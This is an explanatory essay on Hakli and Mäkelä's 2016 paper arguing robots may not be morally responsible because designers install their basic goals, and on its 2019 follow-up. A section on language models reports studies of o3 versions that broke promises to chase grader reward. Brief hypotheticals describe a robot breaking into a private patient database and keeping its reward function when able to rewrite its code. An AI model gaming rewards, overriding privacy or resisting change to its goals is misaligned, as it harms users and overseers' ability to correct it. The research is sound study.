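# Hakli and Mäkelä's "Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility" (2016)

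## What did the paper ask, and which kind of autonomy did it think mattered?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the University of Helsinki philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä ask whether a robot could be morally responsible for what it does, meaning that people could fittingly praise or blame the robot itself as well as its makers or users. They doubt that it could, even if it had every mental capacity of a human adult, because engineers would have given it its basic goals.

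Hakli and Mäkelä presented the paper at a conference on social robots (robots made to interact with people), held at Aarhus University in Denmark from 17 to 21 October 2016. They had a half-hour slot on the Monday afternoon, according to the programme, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016* (2016). IOS Press published the text the same year among the short papers in the proceedings, *What Social Robots Can and Should Do* (2016). The paper reflects both their backgrounds. According to the University of Helsinki's *People* page, Hakli took a master's degree in computer science before his doctorate in philosophy, and Mäkelä had published on collective responsibility.

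Hakli and Mäkelä find two topics in the conference's title question, what social robots can and should do. The first is responsible robotics, which concerns what humans ought to build and what they ought to let robots do. For example, robots should not kill people or leave them useless and unemployed, and if this happens, humans are collectively at fault. The second topic, which the paper pursues, is the responsibility of robots themselves. The two topics affect each other. Rules for handling a tool are inadequate for a moral agent, meaning one that can be morally responsible, so an answer about robots' own responsibility would change what counts as building and using them well.

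Causing harm is not enough for responsibility in this sense. In 1981 a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), a reprint of a 1997 chapter, opens with this case. The arm caused the death, but nobody could sensibly hold a grudge against it. Hakli and Mäkelä want to know what more a robot would need before blame made sense. They try not to prejudge the answer, and at the outset they even leave open the possibility that robots are responsible and humans are not.

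### Two senses of "autonomous"

Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomous." Engineers already call some of their machines autonomous, but those machines may not be autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an autonomous system can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience in ways that help it survive and get better at its tasks, and act without an outside operator or controller. This is engineering autonomy, and its definition doesn't cover where the tasks come from.

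Philosophers use "autonomy" in a sense closer to its Greek roots, *auto* (self) and *nomos* (rule or law). To them, an autonomous agent governs itself, which means it has some control over its own values, desires and principles. Hakli and Mäkelä take one formulation from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who called autonomy a "second-order capacity". A first-order desire is for something, such as a cigarette, while a second-order attitude is about a first-order desire, as when a smoker wishes the craving would go away. Dworkin's autonomous person can examine her first-order desires critically and either identify with them or change them in light of her higher-order preferences and values.

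They also borrow a list from Joel Feinberg, who found four things that people mean when they call a person autonomous:

- the capacity to govern oneself
- the actual condition of governing oneself
- an ideal of character derived from that idea
- the sovereign authority to govern oneself

Hakli and Mäkelä do not say whether they mean autonomy as a capacity, a condition, an ideal or an authority. Blame does not seem to require the ideal or the authority. The difference between the capacity and the condition matters more. A person may be able to govern herself but not do so, for instance because someone has tampered with her values, and their main argument depends on a possibility of that sort.

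Hakli and Mäkelä mention autonomous vehicles only as an example of how engineers use "autonomy", but a self-driving car illustrates the difference well. It can detect a cyclist, predict where she is heading, and slow down without a driver. It might also learn from a winter of icy roads to brake earlier. These abilities give it a lot of engineering autonomy. But a passenger chose its destination, and the manufacturer chose how it trades speed against safety. Learning helps the car serve these goals better but doesn't change them. The car cannot assess whether the trip is worth making, give punctuality less weight, or decide to stop driving.

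Now suppose the car hits the cyclist. Investigators might trace the accident to a sensor, a line of code or a company's decision to sell the car too early. Blaming the car itself would mean holding it responsible for a choice about what to care about, which it never made. Hakli and Mäkelä say that moral responsibility, as philosophers usually understand it, requires something like a capacity to choose one's goals and act freely, and that engineering autonomy does not include that capacity.

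Hakli and Mäkelä assume, without arguing for it, the common view that responsibility requires autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) ties the two together only "on some views", and notes that people can rightly be held responsible for traits they do not approve of. If responsibility required autonomy, and autonomy required full approval of one's own desires, a bad-tempered man who regretted his temper could not be blamed for his outbursts. It is safer to link responsibility to what the encyclopedia calls basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, than to an ideal that few if any reach. Hakli and Mäkelä seem to want the minimal kind, since they ask only that a responsible agent be autonomous "at least in some measure".

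Engineering autonomy does bear on the related question of which humans are responsible. In *Killer robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that the more an autonomous weapon learns from its surroundings, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. At some point, he thought, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He may be right about the programmers, but it does not follow that the machine has the kind of control that would make it a fitting target of blame instead.

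### Self-control and weakness of will

Self-control is closely related to self-government. Hakli and Mäkelä understand self-control roughly as Aristotle did, as the opposite of *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A self-controlled person acts on her better judgement despite temptation, while a weak-willed person might judge that he should stop at two drinks and then order a third. Philosophers commonly count both self-control and self-government as relevant to moral agency, but an agent could have one without much of the other, because self-control concerns whether we act on our judgement, and self-government extends to the values behind that judgement. For example, a man whose father drilled every conviction into him might resist temptation very well and still not govern himself.

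Hakli and Mäkelä end their paper by speculating about a robot that always acted on its own calculations. Such a robot would have a sort of self-control, or perhaps no need for it, because it would have no temptations. They suggest that morality matters to people partly because people are weak. People feel urges to act against their better knowledge, are often unsure what is right, and are painfully aware of being responsible for their choices. Robots may have too much computing power, and be too tireless and consistent, to be moral in the full sense, with capacities that might be "flawless to an amoralizing extent".

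They offer this as a question for later work, but the idea has problems. Aristotle ranked the person who does right gladly above the one who has to struggle to do it, so inner struggle can hardly be a condition of being good, though it may help someone see what morality is for. Uncertainty about right and wrong is also different from weakness, and more computing power might not remove it.

There is also reason to doubt that a very capable robot would be flawless. Dennett considered Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He wrote that cheating was unthinkable for it, and an agent that can only play chess has no other way to do wrong. But he thought that a machine able to monitor its own thinking would have obtrusive thoughts that got in the way of its other activities, and that a mind able to form beliefs about its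 own beliefs can deceive itself and others. On his view, the capacities that responsibility requires bring some weakness with them. The worry about flawless robots therefore fits a chess computer better than it fits the fully equipped robot of the main argument.

### What human adults can do

Most people feel sure that robots are not moral agents. Hakli and Mäkelä share this intuition but give it little weight as evidence, and they try to explain it. They begin with the capacities that adult humans ordinarily think they have, which they sort into six classes.

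| Class | Capacities |
|---|---|
| Intentionality | believing, desiring, intending, self-reflection (having attitudes about one's own attitudes) |
| Rationality and action | reasoning, acting and omitting to act, decision-making and planning, deliberation |
| Sentience | self-awareness, consciousness, emotions, empathy |
| Autonomy | setting goals, self-control, weakness of will, critical reflection on values |
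| Normative understanding | recognising normative reasons, awareness of responsibility, moral reasoning, rule-following |
| Sociality and personhood | social commitment, communication, reciprocity, recognition |

Philosophers have suggested that each of these is necessary for moral agency. Hakli and Mäkelä warn that their list gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions, which they say they are in no position to supply. So an agent might lack some item and still be responsible, or might have every item and still not be responsible, and their own argument depends on the second possibility.

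Including weakness of will in a list of capacities makes more sense if only an agent with its own judgement can fail to act on that judgement. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether a robot could suffer from weakness of will, and remark that designing such a robot may be in nobody's interest.

Hakli and Mäkelä considered how the most sophisticated robot imaginable would fare against the list. In 2016, they thought that most roboticists and many philosophers would grant robots beliefs, intentions and desires, if "desire" means a pro-attitude, any state that favours something. If robots have those, they can also act towards goals, plan, decide and omit to act. The disputes begin with higher-order attitudes, deliberation and the setting of goals, and extend to sentience, normative understanding and personhood.

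To show what setting one's own goals involves, Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story about a soldier's son who takes on many of his tyrannical father's beliefs and values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years, killing for a living begins to trouble him. He thinks over the army's aims and his own, goes through a long crisis of identity, gives up nearly everything he has valued and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible about a man, and they ask whether anyone can even imagine it about a robot. In one of their examples, a robot gets bored with its factory job and takes up mathematics. In another, a robot wonders whether to leave its mathematics and rescue a child from under the neighbour's back yard. These examples sound comical, but that only reflects the intuition that robots don't set their own goals in this way, which still needs explaining.

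### Granting robots every capacity

Hakli and Mäkelä observe that philosophers who try to show that robots cannot be responsible often pick a capacity, suggest that responsibility requires it, and argue that robots lack it.

Some writers have used John Searle's Chinese Room argument against robot responsibility, though Searle himself was attacking the idea that a program gives a machine real thoughts. He imagined a man who produces correct replies in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any of it, and concluded that running a program does not amount to understanding. Dennett holds that responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's beliefs and desires about one's desires, and he saw little sign of it in Deep Blue. Raffaele Rodogno argues that grasping morality takes both feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate, and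 that current robots are therefore not moral agents.

Sparrow focuses on the capacity to suffer. He argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can conceive of punishing or rewarding them, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he would not count any of this as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Christian Neuhäuser doubts that robots have several of the capacities in question, including an evaluative system for considering actions from a moral point of view.

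Hakli and Mäkelä think this is a good strategy in general. Its drawback is that roboticists can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots, and they have claimed that they can implement virtually all of these capacities. This reply works better against some philosophers than others. If Searle is right, no program will ever suffice. Sparrow leaves the question open but believes that machines will never meet his conditions. Promising to build a conscious robot is also much easier than building one. Still, a philosopher who rests the whole case on a missing capacity has to defend that case again each time engineers report an advance.

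Hakli and Mäkelä suppose, for the sake of argument, that robots come to have higher-order intentionality, consciousness and emotions. They also suppose that these robots can reflect critically on their values, adopt the ones best supported by reasons, and be aware of the consequences of what they do. They then ask whether such robots would be morally responsible.

Dennett held that a machine with a wholly invented past could in principle have all the capabilities, dispositions, strengths and weaknesses of a real person, and would then deserve the same moral standing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer "Not necessarily!" They follow the philosopher Alfred Mele in thinking it also matters how an agent acquired its capacities and values.

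## Why might a robot with every human capacity still not be responsible?

Hakli and Mäkelä quote in full a story about two philosophers from Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He fails to persuade her, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase every value that competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. When she reflects critically on her priorities, she reaches the same conclusions Ann would, and she fully approves of her new life.

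Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. He has made them alike in every psychological respect that matters, so the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. Philosophers call this kind of account history-sensitive. Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view, writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also argues that the origin of a person's values is largely irrelevant to blame.

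We can't yet conclude much about robots from Beth's story. Part of what seems wrong in her case is that the dean took away a way of life she valued, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need a more general account of what can go wrong, and they find one in the same book.

### Compelled attitudes

In Mele's terms, to shed a pro-attitude is to get rid of it or weaken it significantly. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology keeps her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could shed it. Such an attitude can still be her own, as when a woman has practised honesty for so many years that she can no longer stop caring about it. A pro-attitude is compelled if it is unsheddable and came about in a way that deprived the agent of control over having it.

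Under Mele's condition, an agent does not authentically possess a pro-attitude during a period in which it is compelled, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. The exception covers, for example, a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes. Meeting the condition is necessary for authenticity but not sufficient, so an attitude might meet it and still be inauthentic for some other reason. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument requires only that attitudes failing the condition be inauthentic.

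Mele extended the idea to agents who never had other values. Suppose a devil creates an agent who already has certain unsheddable pro-attitudes, identifies with them, and has reasons for doing so. The devil did not bypass the agent's control over its mental life, because the agent had none yet. Mele still thinks it reasonable to regard some of these attitudes as compelled, and calls them "compelled innate pro-attitudes." He applies the same label when somebody engineers an agent's attitudes after it comes into existence but before it has any relevant control over its mental life. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position.

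### The argument in steps

They do not number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. A robot needs at least one pro-attitude in order to do anything, including learn.
3. The robot's designers install this basic pro-attitude.
4. The robot cannot shed it.
5. An attitude that others installed and that the agent cannot shed is compelled. The robot did not arrange this, so it does not possess the attitude autonomously.
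6. The robot's responsibility for actions rooted in that attitude is therefore undermined.

Hakli and Mäkelä use reinforcement learning to answer the objection that a robot that learns might be responsible, since even its designers cannot predict how it will behave. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function.

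Suppose a hospital robot gets 10 points for delivering a dose, loses 1 point for each minute of delay, and loses 100 points for knocking someone over. At first it always takes the shortest route, down the main corridor. Then it learns that the corridor is so crowded at noon that it has a 5 percent chance of knocking someone over. The noon trip is worth 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 points on average, while a detour that takes two extra minutes is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot starts taking the detour. It also learns to speak softly at night, because startled patients step into its path, and to be friendly to nurses, because nurses who like it hold doors open. After a year it has habits and preferences that nobody programmed.

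A robot's policy determines what it does in each situation. Learning changes the policy to raise the expected total reward, but it does not change the reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä count the reward function as a pro-attitude by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining what a system does in terms of beliefs and desires. Without a reward function or something like it, the robot would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn. The robot comes to favour soft speech and friendly nurses because favouring them raises its reward. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it makes no difference whether a robot learns or comes fully programmed.

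Hakli and Mäkelä say little about why the robot could not get rid of R, but we can supply a reason. Suppose the robot has the password to its own code. If it judges every option by its present R, it will keep R because it expects that a rewritten version of itself would deliver less medicine. The obstacle is psychological rather than physical, as Mele's definition requires.

Patrick Hew had already made a similar point in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015). He observed that a machine-learning system modifies its programs in the light of experience, but the program that makes the changes stays as a human wrote it. In evolutionary computing, a human specifies how candidate solutions multiply and which of them survive. On Hew's criterion, a machine is not a moral agent if all its rules ultimately come from humans outside it. This excludes learning robots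 as well as simple devices such as mousetraps. Hew avoids excluding people by stipulating that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules, but he does not explain how she came to do so.

### Genes and upbringing

People do not choose their genes, their parents or the country they grow up in, so if outside influences ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä know that this is the standard objection to arguments that robots are not free because they are programmed, and they deny that they are making such an argument. They accept that external factors may determine human character too. In their view, only some kinds of external determination threaten autonomy, and programming resembles what happened to Beth more than it resembles growing up.

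Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots, which cannot shed the attitudes their designers programmed, with a soldier's son who was able to shed the values his father gave him and became a peace activist.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the son's military values correspond to what the hospital robot learned, not to its reward function. He gave them up because killing had begun to trouble him, and presumably he did not choose to be troubled. A robot could go through something similar if its basic goal were to reduce suffering and its commanders had taught it to do this by winning wars. After two years of fighting, it might notice that the wars cause more suffering than they prevent, and give up fighting for peace work. It would have rejected nearly everything its commanders taught it but kept its basic goal. The son's story shows that people can reject values they absorbed from others, but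 he may have relied on some deeper concern that he could not have rejected.

### Reflection and the basic goal

Hakli and Mäkelä have granted that robots can adopt the values they think reasons best support, which is hard to reconcile with an unsheddable goal. Suppose the hospital robot reflects on its work and concludes that sitting with dying patients matters more than delivering medicine on time. If it can then stop caring about R, its basic goal was sheddable. If it cannot, it seems to lack part of a capacity that Hakli and Mäkelä granted. Their case would then rest on a missing capacity, which they set out to avoid.

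They could reply that the robot can reflect on R but will always approve of it, because it judges everything by R. Beth's reflection supports her new values in much the same way. This reply works best for a robot with a single basic goal. People often criticise one of their concerns in light of another, as when someone decides that her ambition is driving away too many friends. A robot with several basic goals could do this too, and over time it might give up any one of them in light of the others.

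A robot might decide that its basic goal is bad but be unable to stop pursuing it, like an addict who hates his addiction. Frankfurt could excuse this robot without asking about its history, since it isn't wholeheartedly behind what it does. Mele's account therefore makes a difference mainly for robots that approve of the goals their designers gave them.

A robot's need for some goal to get started also does not mean it must keep that goal. Newborn babies turn their mouths towards anything that touches their cheeks, a reflex that helps them feed and fades after a few months. An engineer could similarly give a robot intense curiosity to get it learning, and let it lose the curiosity once it had found other things to care about.

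In his 1995 book, Mele described Athena, an agent who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values already in place, but who can shed any of her pro-attitudes. He argued that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from possessing them autonomously. Mele, who discusses Athena again in 2025, has never committed himself to the view that such a being is possible. But if she is, starting out with values one did not choose is compatible with autonomy, and the trouble for robots would have to come from being unable to shed their values.

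### Innate human drives

Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent. Mele agrees, and suggests in *Moral responsibility and agents' histories* (2009) that most readers who excuse Beth would also excuse her if a brain tumour had caused the same sudden change. This is plausible, and it avoids an odd result. If compulsion required an agent, a robot with unsheddable goals could become autonomous just because its goals came from a random error rather than an engineer.

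But evolution gave people goals too. A baby wants food, warmth and company, and wants pain to stop. She has these drives before she has any control over her mental life, and she will never be able to shed most of them. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse to eat, but she still feels hungry. By Mele's definitions, these drives look a lot like compelled innate pro-attitudes.

If people are responsible even though their drives are compelled, because they can resist those drives and weigh them against other concerns, then a robot that could resist its basic goal should be responsible too. It seems more promising to say that ordinary human development does not deprive anyone of control, since it is how people come to have control. But an engineer who builds a reflective robot also gives it control that it did not have before. And Mele introduced the devil example to show that an attitude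 can be compelled even when there was no earlier control to bypass.

Mele observes that newborns are not responsible for anything, but they grow into children who are responsible for some small things, such as being kind to a playmate. The first act a child is responsible for must therefore come from a state of mind she is not responsible for. Unless nobody is ever responsible for anything, an unchosen starting point cannot rule out responsibility by itself. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a child can shed her early values, while a robot cannot shed its basic goal. For that reply to work, they would have to compare the robot's goal with the child's most basic drives, not with the manners her parents taught her.

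### Does one compelled goal affect every action?

The conclusion covers actions "rooted in" compelled attitudes, which might mean every action the robot would not have performed without its basic goal. Without that goal the robot would do nothing, so the conclusion would cover everything it does. But a human with no innate drives would probably do nothing either, so this reading also threatens human responsibility.

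On a narrower reading, an action is rooted in an attitude if the attitude explains why the agent did that and not something else. Suppose engineers give a robot a desire for knowledge that it cannot shed, and it wants to see a patient's private file. Asking the patient and breaking into the database would satisfy its curiosity equally well. It breaks in because it has thought about privacy and decided it is unimportant. The compelled desire explains why the robot wanted the file but not why it broke in, so the robot might be to blame for the break-in. By contrast, if all of the hospital robot's preferences exist because they raise R, then R explains which corridor it takes as well as why it delivers medicine.

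Mele's own distinctions allow the narrower reading. According to *Beyond History*, he distinguishes autonomy in developing an attitude, autonomy in continuing to have it, and autonomy regarding its influence on one's behaviour. A robot might lack autonomy in having its basic goal but still have some autonomy regarding how that goal influences its behaviour.

Mele also does not think that implanted attitudes always remove responsibility. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief, and the next morning Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele thinks it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil deserves no credit. Phil would very likely have helped anyway, so the implant did not make the difference. But if a robot would do nothing without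 its installed goal, the goal always makes a difference of some kind, which is why the two readings of "rooted in" matter so much.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Hakli and Mäkelä state their conclusion with varying confidence. In the cautious passages, they say that having all the capacities "may not be enough" for responsibility, that basic goals "seem to be practically unsheddable," and that the paper aims to diagnose a common intuition rather than settle whether robots can be responsible. Elsewhere they say outright that robots "cannot be morally responsible" because other agents designed and programmed their character. The argument supports the cautious version better, because at most it excludes robots whose actions are rooted in goals that they cannot shed and did not arrange to have. Athena's case suggests that being designed is not enough by itself to rule out responsibility.

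The unqualified version of the argument also conflates goals with capacities. Hakli and Mäkelä write that engineering a capacity undermines responsibility, but Mele's condition concerns pro-attitudes, and their reward-function example concerns a goal. Engineered capacities seem much less of a threat to responsibility. If surgeons restored a patient's ability to reason, she would be more responsible for what she did afterwards.

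Mele's later work gives them less help than his 1995 book. Mele now relies on a narrower principle, which excuses an agent when all of the following hold:

- For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do the thing in question.
- The agent was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators recently and radically changed the values, without the agent's consent and through no fault of the agent's.
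- The new values leave the agent either unable to do otherwise or able to do otherwise only because of other implanted values.

This applies to cases like Beth's if her old values ruled out what she now does, but not to a newly built robot, which has no long-standing values for anyone to overturn.

Mele imagines newly made agents called "minutelings." Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years, then combine each with a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including pseudo-memories. A minuteling lives for no more than a minute, and Mele is agnostic about whether it would be responsible for a decision it made in that time. His later principle does not settle the robot's case either, so Hakli and Mäkelä have to rely on his earlier and more contestable claim about attitudes that are compelled from the start.

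### An application to language models

One can also apply the argument to language models, though Hakli and Mäkelä did not. Developers choose values for these models, but instilling them is harder. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), for example, organises its description of how the company's models should behave around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and training adjusts the model to score higher. A model can get high reward without representing reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, had come to pursue reward anyway. They used made-up documents to train copies of each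 version to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing and keeping a promise. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 40 and 24 percent for an early version. In this run, at least, training seems to have produced a tendency to pursue reward that the developers did not intend. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya also found that explicit reasoning about reward increased during o3's training, but they warn that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects a final goal or a means to something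 else. The premise that designers install a basic goal therefore fits language models only loosely. A model's most basic goal, if it has one, might be neither its reward nor the values its developer chose, and these experiments did not test whether the model could shed it.

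## How did the argument grow out of work on groups and into the 2019 article?

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots began as an argument about groups. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a company, a committee or a state can itself be to blame for something, not just the people in it. A group treated as an agent distinct from its members is called a collective agent. In a 2007 article, "Collective Agents and Moral Responsibility", Mäkelä argued that it would always be unfair to hold collective agents morally responsible. The article later became part of his doctoral thesis, *Collective Responsibility* (2013).

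Mäkelä granted, for the sake of argument, that some groups act intentionally, although many opponents of group responsibility deny that groups can act at all, because groups have no minds with which to form intentions. He asked whether blaming such groups would be fair, and pointed out that children also act intentionally but it is not fair to hold them morally responsible. The robot paper likewise grants the disputed capacities and objects to robot responsibility on other grounds.

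As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise it, the 2007 argument has two parts. The first concerns what a group values. Suppose some neighbours form an association to keep a swimming pool open. Their reason for founding it becomes the core of the association's values, and the voting rules they adopt serve as its capacity for critical reflection. The association always reflects from the standpoint of a purpose that its members gave it.

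The second part is about what a group does. The association can sign a lease only if some member signs it, and can raise fees only if some member collects them. Each member controls their own contribution and knowingly makes it as part of what the association is doing. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the members are ultimately responsible, even when the group shows perfect self-control and acts on its own better judgement.

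### Groups that disagree with all their members

The argument was aimed mainly at Philip Pettit, who thinks some groups are as fit to be held responsible as any person. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

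| Question | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the protection work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

If the employees vote directly on the pay rise, all three vote to keep it. But if a chairperson takes a vote on each of the three considerations and derives the decision from the results, each consideration passes by two votes to one, and the company gives up the rise that every employee wanted to keep. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose have to reason in something like the second way, or they will end up with inconsistent views. A group that does so can have attitudes that are discontinuous with those of its members, so we can't work out what the group thinks about a question from what its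 members think about it.

Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the group only appears independent, because its members designed it to work this way. The employees want a company that sticks to its reasons, so they set up a procedure that will sometimes overrule them. When it does, they still control the company, because it has the attitudes they wanted it to have.

The reply is convincing for these three employees, who could change the procedure tomorrow, but less so for an old company whose founders are dead. Pettit notes that a group's earlier decisions can commit it on later questions, so present members may inherit commitments that none of them made. Hakli and Mäkelä can still say that the company acts only through its present members, who could refuse to take part. But if each member does a small job carefully and in good faith, and the results combine into a disaster that nobody could have foreseen,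 the members control their own contributions without being to blame for the outcome. Pettit would allow that the company itself might be responsible, whereas on Mäkelä's view it seems that nobody is.

### Why compare robots with groups?

Writers on robot ethics have often compared robots with animals, but Hakli and Mäkelä think groups are a better comparison for questions about responsibility. Animals can feel, as we can, but they differ from us in rationality, which people usually cite when they call adult humans moral agents. Comparing robots with animals therefore tends to lead to discussion of how we should treat robots rather than what robots might be responsible for. Groups resemble us in rationality. Like robots, they can also outperform individual humans at some cognitive tasks because they have more memory or computing power.

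The most important similarity between groups and robots is that humans make both. If a group's dependence on its makers prevents it from being responsible, the same might be true of a robot.

The comparison with groups fits less well if robots have consciousness and emotions, as the main argument grants, because few people would attribute these to a company. The analogy alone also doesn't settle whether robots can be responsible. According to Altehenger, Menges and Schulte's *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Migle Laukyte and Christian List used a parallel between artificial agents and groups to argue that AI systems *can* be responsible. Someone who agrees with Pettit about companies will find that conclusion more natural than Mäkelä's.

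Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that their argument about groups "does not fully carry over" to robots. A group always depends on its members, but a finished robot can act without continuous human control. The swimming pool association would do nothing if all its members were asleep, whereas a delivery robot would keep delivering while its engineers slept.

This removes the second part of the 2007 argument, since a robot doesn't act through its makers in the way a group acts through its members. The first part survives in a weaker form. Engineers give a robot its purpose, but they may have done so years ago and have no say in what it does now. To show that the robot still isn't responsible, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why its design matters after the engineers' control has ended. They can use Mele's history-sensitive account, on which the way an agent came by its values can undermine its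 autonomy long after the manipulators have left. Beth's new values, for example, are inauthentic even if her brainwashers no longer supervise her.

### What changed in 2019

Hakli and Mäkelä developed the paper into *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), a seventeen-page article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. They kept the main question, the analogy with groups, and the reliance on Mele.

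Hakli and Mäkelä make a firmer claim about robots in 2019 than in 2016, when they suggested only that one could "try and argue" that robots are manipulated "by practical necessity". In the 2019 article, they ask whether it is conceptually possible for robots to be morally responsible, and argue that products of engineering cannot be autonomous in the relevant sense. If they are right, no future advance in robotics will make robots morally responsible.

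A conceptual claim is harder to defend than a practical one. Every robot anyone will ever build may have some goal it cannot shed. But to show that a responsible robot is conceptually impossible, Hakli and Mäkelä need to rule out even an imaginary robot that, like Mele's Athena, can shed any of its values. Defining a robot as a product of engineering doesn't rule this out, because we'd still need to know why engineering must always produce a goal the robot cannot shed.

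Hakli summarized the article's conclusion in *Can AI be responsible?*, a talk at Aalto University based on the article. "AI" in the title could mean AI agents or AI research, and he argued that only the research can be responsible. The 2016 paper similarly distinguishes the responsibility of robots from responsible robotics.

### Responsibility gaps

The 2019 article opens with a problem absent from the earlier paper. Since Aristotle, philosophers have thought that people are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that people give up some of this control and knowledge when they let learning machines trade stocks, diagnose patients or drive cars. What a program does after it has learned often surprises even its programmers.

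Suppose a bank's trading program learns a strategy that nobody at the bank anticipated, and it wipes out a pension fund. The programmers did not choose the strategy, and the managers did not know about it. Even by pooling their knowledge, the people at the bank could not have predicted the trades. If the program isn't responsible either, it seems that nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term associated with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

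This problem is worse for Hakli and Mäkelä with robots than it was for Mäkelä with groups. When Mäkelä denied that groups were responsible, he could usually point to members who were. But the more a robot acts without human control, the harder it is to point to a responsible human. Some philosophers have suggested holding the machine responsible, but Hakli and Mäkelä reject this. Others have suggested holding a collective responsible when no individual is, but Mäkelä rejected that in his earlier work.

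The gap may be smaller than it looks. Mäkelä distinguishes retrospective responsibility, praise or blame for something past, from prospective responsibility, a duty about the future, like a lifeguard's duty to make sure no one drowns. The bank had a duty to test its program and limit how much it could lose. If it neglected that duty, we can blame the bank, or on Mäkelä's view the people who run it, even though none of them could have predicted the particular trades. A gap remains only where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible.

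Even a real responsibility gap would not show that the machine was responsible, because sometimes no one is to blame for a disaster, however much people want someone to be. The size of the gap also depends on what kind of responsibility is missing. Altehenger and colleagues note that some writers in this debate ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who has to explain and justify what happened. They argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in a third sense, which involves neither.

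### Sharing responsibility with machines

Hakli and Mäkelä oppose two versions of the idea that humans and machines may be responsible together when neither can be fully responsible. In the first, robots are not full moral agents but influence people's behaviour enough to be partially responsible for the results. In the second, humans and machines form hybrid agents, collective agents with both human and artificial members, and the machines bear some of the responsibility for what the whole does.

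They cite the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson as an example of the first view. In *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009), Hanson argues that when a student looks up a book in an online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the software, the hardware and the database. He calls this extended agency. He then imagines a murder in which one person provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that only the humans knew what they were doing and were free to do otherwise. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it happens, and it could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the responsibility belongs to the humans and the car as a whole.

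This reasoning fails because something can be necessary for a crime without being part of the criminal. The murder also could not have happened without the victim, who took part by running into the street, but nobody thinks the victim shares responsibility for it. Hanson allows us to ignore things that are constant or unimportant, such as gravity or the make of the car, but the victim is neither.

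Hanson also argues that his view explains why a woman has more responsibility when she drives a car than when she rides a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, so he thinks the difference must come from the larger agencies she belongs to. A simpler explanation is that she can do more harm in some of these situations, so she has to be more careful.

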